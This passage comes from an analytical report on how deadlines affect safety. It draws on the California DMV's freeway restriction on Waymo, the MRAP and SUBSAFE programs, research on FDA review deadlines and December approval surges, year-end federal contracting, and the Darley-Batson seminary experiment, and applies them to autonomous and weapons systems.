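The DMV changed both of Waymo's permits, for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains. Waymo therefore cannot keep driving on the freeways by calling its trips tests. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, so it has no fixed end date.

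Waymo then also stopped using freeways in other states, which the DMV could not have ordered. This was its second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV also said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo had evidently put cars back on freeways before it had a reliable solution. It may have thought the problem was fixed or been in a hurry. Journalists assembled a public record of Uber's internal deadlines, but there is none for Waymo, so the incidents cannot be blamed on schedule pressure.

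State oversight of Waymo in California worked better than Arizona's oversight of Uber had in 2018. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after a car killed Elaine Herzberg, whereas California acted before anyone was injured. California could also bar Waymo from freeways while letting it keep operating on city streets, where it had a long record. A regulator that could only allow or forbid the whole service might have waited for stronger evidence before acting.

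### Weak deadlines, mature technology or strong safeguards?

The MRAP program's safety commitments held even though its deadline was pressing. The defense secretary had made the trucks his top priority, and troops were dying while they waited for them. But the deadline differed from the one for the shuttle's Node 2 launch because the Pentagon could miss its end-of-2007 target and still benefit from every truck that had arrived. Deadlines may do less harm when a buyer can accept part of an order on time and the rest later.

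The MRAP trucks offer the best evidence that mature technology helps a program keep its safety commitments. GAO called the use of existing technology the biggest difference between this purchase and most others. The Army and Marines had used small numbers of MRAPs to clear bombs from roads since 2003, so they already knew the hulls worked. Money and priority also helped, though GAO could not measure how much. They cannot have been enough on their own, since the interceptor program also had a president's backing and billions of dollars.

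The rollovers show that a mature design can still be untested in some conditions. The hull had been proven against bombs, but thousands of ordinary drivers had not yet driven the trucks along canal roads. Waymo similarly did well on streets where its cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles and had problems on freeways, where they had driven far fewer. Freeway construction zones may also be harder to drive through, so the contrast does not prove that experience made the difference.

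SUBSAFE is the strongest case for a safeguard. The Navy kept building nuclear submarines after 1963, and the clearest change was in how it certified them. New technology is therefore a less likely explanation for the loss record than if the Navy had switched to a different kind of vessel. The safeguard is harder to separate from the deadline, because SUBSAFE works partly by giving the decision to people who are not responsible for the date. The *Columbia* board gives no example of an auditor keeping a finished submarine in port, so the evidence comes from the rules and the loss record, not from a documented clash with a schedule.

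Of the three explanations, the evidence most clearly rules out the idea that a program needs a weak deadline to keep its safety commitments. None of these programs combined immature technology with a fixed date, so they don't show whether a strong safeguard would be enough for one that did.

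## Measured effects of deadlines on quality and safety

The programs described so far cannot show how often deadlines do harm, because most of them attracted attention by going wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 programs have tight deadlines, and one program in ten has a serious accident whether or not its deadline is tight. About nine of the ten programs with accidents will have had tight deadlines, even though the deadlines did not affect the accident rate. An investigator who studied only those ten programs would find schedule pressure in nearly all of them. NASA's managers made a similar mistake the night before *Challenger* launched, when they looked for an effect of temperature only among flights with damaged O-rings.

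Internal records can help explain a single accident, but estimating the general effect of deadlines requires comparing decisions made near a deadline with similar decisions made at other times. Researchers can do this where an organization makes hundreds of similar decisions and someone records how each one turned out. Drug approvals and government contracts meet those conditions much better than weapons do. The Pentagon's own studies of late programs examined whether testing causes delay, not how deadlines affect quality or safety.

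### The drug regulator's review clock

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for deciding. That year Congress let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted a "review clock" that starts when a company submits its application. The FDA has six months to review priority drugs, which treat conditions that have no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing treatments. For standard drugs it had 12 months at first and 10 after 1997.

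The FDA had to meet its deadline on 90% of applications or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. A late application could no longer count toward that target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry with it.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tested whether the FDA's review clock changed the timing of its decisions. Using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a not-yet-approved drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the clock, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. From the sixth month to the eighth, the chance fell nearly twelvefold. Before the clock existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

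Approvals of standard drugs also tracked the deadline, peaking in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months and in the tenth month once it was 10. This shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline. However, the drop in approvals after the 10-month deadline was less clear and could have been due to chance.

### Safety problems after approvals near the deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first comparison of drug safety, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, between drugs approved shortly before a review deadline and other drugs subject to a review deadline. A drug had a severe safety problem, by their definition, if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Fourteen percent of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3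 percent of the others.

The FDA objected that Carpenter's data contained mistakes, and he acknowledged some of them. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others.

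The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. Those percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of missing warnings could change the result this much. If approvals near the deadline were no riskier than others, a gap as large as the corrected one would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two groups of drugs may have differed in some way unrelated to haste.

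In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for that possibility in a study of 337 drugs by controlling for the disease, the year of application, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are so rare, though, that the second figure must be based on very few drugs.

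In *Time Enough for Safety*, Andreas Schick, Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, also disputed these results. They argued that the 2012 analysis had omitted obvious differences between drugs and still contained clear errors. When they corrected both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant."

### Rushed reviews or harder drugs?

The most useful check comes from a separate team, because Carpenter worked on both studies above and Nardinelli worked on the main replies. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of nearly 12 years, 71 of them had at least one new safety problem. Approval near the deadline was associated with 1.9 times the rate of such problems (plausible range 1.19 to 3.05).

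Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems, so quick decisions were not dangerous in themselves. One explanation is that reviewers finish simple drugs early, while difficult ones take until the deadline and would cause more problems however long the review lasted. If so, the deadline does not cause the higher rate of problems among drugs approved near it.

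Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that the FDA had approved after reviews of similar length before 1992, when reviews had no deadline. Difficult drugs should have taken a long time to review in both periods, so the comparison partly controls for difficulty. They reported that the results supported their main finding. But the FDA's staff, its budget and the drugs themselves also changed after 1992, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the deadline's effect.

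*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Schick's team found no association between the timing of approval and later boxed warnings or withdrawals in an internal FDA database of 219 drugs. They suggested that reviewers could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had. However, the sample included only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, so the team could easily have missed a moderate effect. Downing's team also counted the FDA's safety communications, so it had 123 events to analyze.

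*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is good evidence that the law did not make drugs much more dangerous overall, but weak evidence about deadlines, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The extra staff could have improved most decisions while the deadlines made some last-minute ones worse.

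Review deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. They probably also made some approvals worse, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and these studies cannot show which drugs would have been safer after another two months of review.

### From drug reviews to weapons tests

Carpenter and colleagues used records of the FDA's advisory committees to investigate how deadlines cause harm. They suggest that the harm arises at the end of a review, when staff should be settling the drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. This part of the finding applies fairly well to autonomous systems, because instructions and limits on use also come late in a weapons program. The V-22's manual did not adequately warn pilots about fast descents.

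A Pentagon project leader who reports on speed every month also faces much the same incentives as a drug regulator. An agency that misses a deadline is punished soon and in a way everyone can measure, while the harm from a bad decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues studied, the median time from approval to the first safety problem was 4.2 years.

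Two differences suggest that deadlines could do more harm in weapons programs than in drug review, although nobody can calculate how much more from drug data. FDA reviewers examine clinical trials that a company has already finished, so a review deadline shortens only the review. A fielding deadline can shorten the tests themselves, as it did for the missile interceptors. The FDA also does not develop or use the drugs it reviews, while a military service often manages a weapon's development, tests it and then fields it.

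### The December surge

People also rush to finish work before dates that are not official deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for about 15 percent of American approvals and 21 percent of those elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of every month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect where people do not celebrate it.

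As far as Cohen and colleagues knew, none of these countries judges its regulator by the number of drugs it approves by December. The FDA's budget year ends in September, so a formal annual quota would have produced a surge in approvals then. The researchers concluded that officials were finishing pending work before a natural break.

In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The American estimate is fairly imprecise when drugs are compared only with others approved for the same disease in the same year. The difference was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, as one would expect if reviewers had less time for each drug.

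The researchers checked several other explanations. To test whether companies had timed their riskiest applications to reach reviewers at the busiest moment, they identified the American drugs that would have been due in December if reviews had run on time. Those drugs had no more adverse effects than others. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others. The result held after the researchers adjusted for how widely patients used each drug, which matters because a popular, safe drug can collect more reports than a dangerous one that few people take.

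Cohen and colleagues also estimated the harm from the rush. In the two markets, regulators approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had about 1,200 adverse reports. A 20 percent increase would add roughly 18,500 reports a year. Since 7.6 percent of American reports involved a death, that gives about 1,400 deaths, or up to 9,000 under other assumptions. These estimates are much less certain than the surge itself, because a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the calculation attributes every extra report to haste.

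The same researchers acknowledged that they could not measure the benefit to patients who received a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a faster review could do more good than harm. But that would be an argument for relaxing the standard all year, not for examining a drug less carefully because it came up for review in December. One of their proposals was a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during the rush would stay off the market until officials reviewed them again in January.

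The study suggests that removing a formal deadline for an autonomous system may not remove the rush. Program staff could still hurry to finish before a new budget year, a change of commander or a holiday. An investigator who looked only for a written deadline would miss that pressure. The study cannot show whether weapons testers behave this way. Engineers who have to make a machine work may also have less freedom than drug reviewers to finish early by signing a form.

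### Contracts signed in the last week of the budget year

Government contracts resemble weapons programs more than drug approvals do. The US budget year ends on September 30, and agencies usually lose money they have not committed by then. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week.

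A September spending surge is not necessarily wasteful, because an agency may sensibly hold money back for emergencies and then spend what is left. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at quality, using ratings of nearly 700 major information technology projects from a public government website. The ratings combined the judgment of the agency's chief information officer with measures of cost and schedule.

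Projects that began with a last-week contract had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on the statistical method. If half of ordinary projects fell below a certain rating, 69 percent of the year-end projects would fall below it under the low estimate, and 85 percent under the high estimate. Either difference would be large, but its size is uncertain because the estimates vary widely.

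Congress had allowed the Justice Department to carry some unspent money into later years, so the department had less reason to spend everything by September 30. Its year-end technology projects did not show the drop in quality seen at other agencies. This supports the view that expiring money caused the drop, since a general autumn decline in officials' work should have affected the Justice Department too. But it was only one department with a small number of projects, and it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

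Haste is only one possible explanation for the lower ratings. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, agencies fund their most valuable projects first and keep a reserve for urgent needs. If none arise, they spend the reserve on less valuable projects. A low rating could therefore reflect a poor choice of project, careless work on the contract, or both.

Much of this applies to software for autonomous systems, which governments also buy through contracts with signing deadlines. An official who has to commit money this week has little time to specify how the supplier will test the product, and a vague contract can cause trouble long after the deadline. But the study measured project quality, not injuries or dangerous failures. Congress also generally gives the Pentagon two years to commit research money and three to commit money for buying weapons, so the September deadline puts less pressure on many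 weapons programs than on an office buying computer services.

### Seminary students in a hurry

Drug approvals and contracts reveal little about people's values, which John Darley and Daniel Batson tested more directly in an experiment at Princeton Theological Seminary, described in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They asked 40 students training for religious work to walk to another building and give a short talk. About half were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help an injured man after two religious officials walk past him. The others were to discuss jobs for seminary graduates.

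The experimenters told some students that they were already late, others that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed an accomplice of the experimenters, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

| How hurried the student was | Students | Stopped or found help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
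| Due now | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The difference between the first and last groups is large, but the groups were small. If hurry had no effect, a difference at least that large between groups of 8 and 10 students would arise about 4 percent of the time. If one more late student had stopped to help, that figure would have been about 14 percent, and most researchers would have called the comparison inconclusive. The middle group fits the pattern, which strengthens the case somewhat. The helping rates are too uncertain to apply to other people.

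Darley and Batson also reported that the topic of the talk made no significant difference. Ten of the 19 students with the parable of the Good Samaritan helped (53 percent), compared with 6 of the 21 others (29 percent). With so few students, a real effect of that size could easily fail a test of significance. In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald calculated that the results favored some effect over none. He argued that the data did not support the conclusion, often repeated in retellings of the study, that thinking about the parable does not make anyone more helpful.

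The experiment is therefore better evidence that hurry weakens people's response to a stranger in trouble than that stated values are useless. It suggests that staff at a defense department or a company may sincerely believe in a principle such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and still not act on it when they are late. The comparison is also loose because the students acted alone, had a few minutes and had made no specific promise to help people in doorways. An engineer usually has weeks, colleagues and a written test plan, any of which might make a commitment easier to keep, though colleagues can also add to the pressure.

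The reason the late students walked on is also uncertain. Darley and Batson thought that some had not fully taken in what they saw, while others arrived looking upset, as if torn between helping the man and helping the experimenter who was relying on them. In 1978, Batson and other colleagues followed this up with undergraduates who met a person in distress on the way to an appointment. Most of the hurried students stopped when punctuality mattered little, but they were much less likely to help if the experimenters had told them that arriving on time was important.
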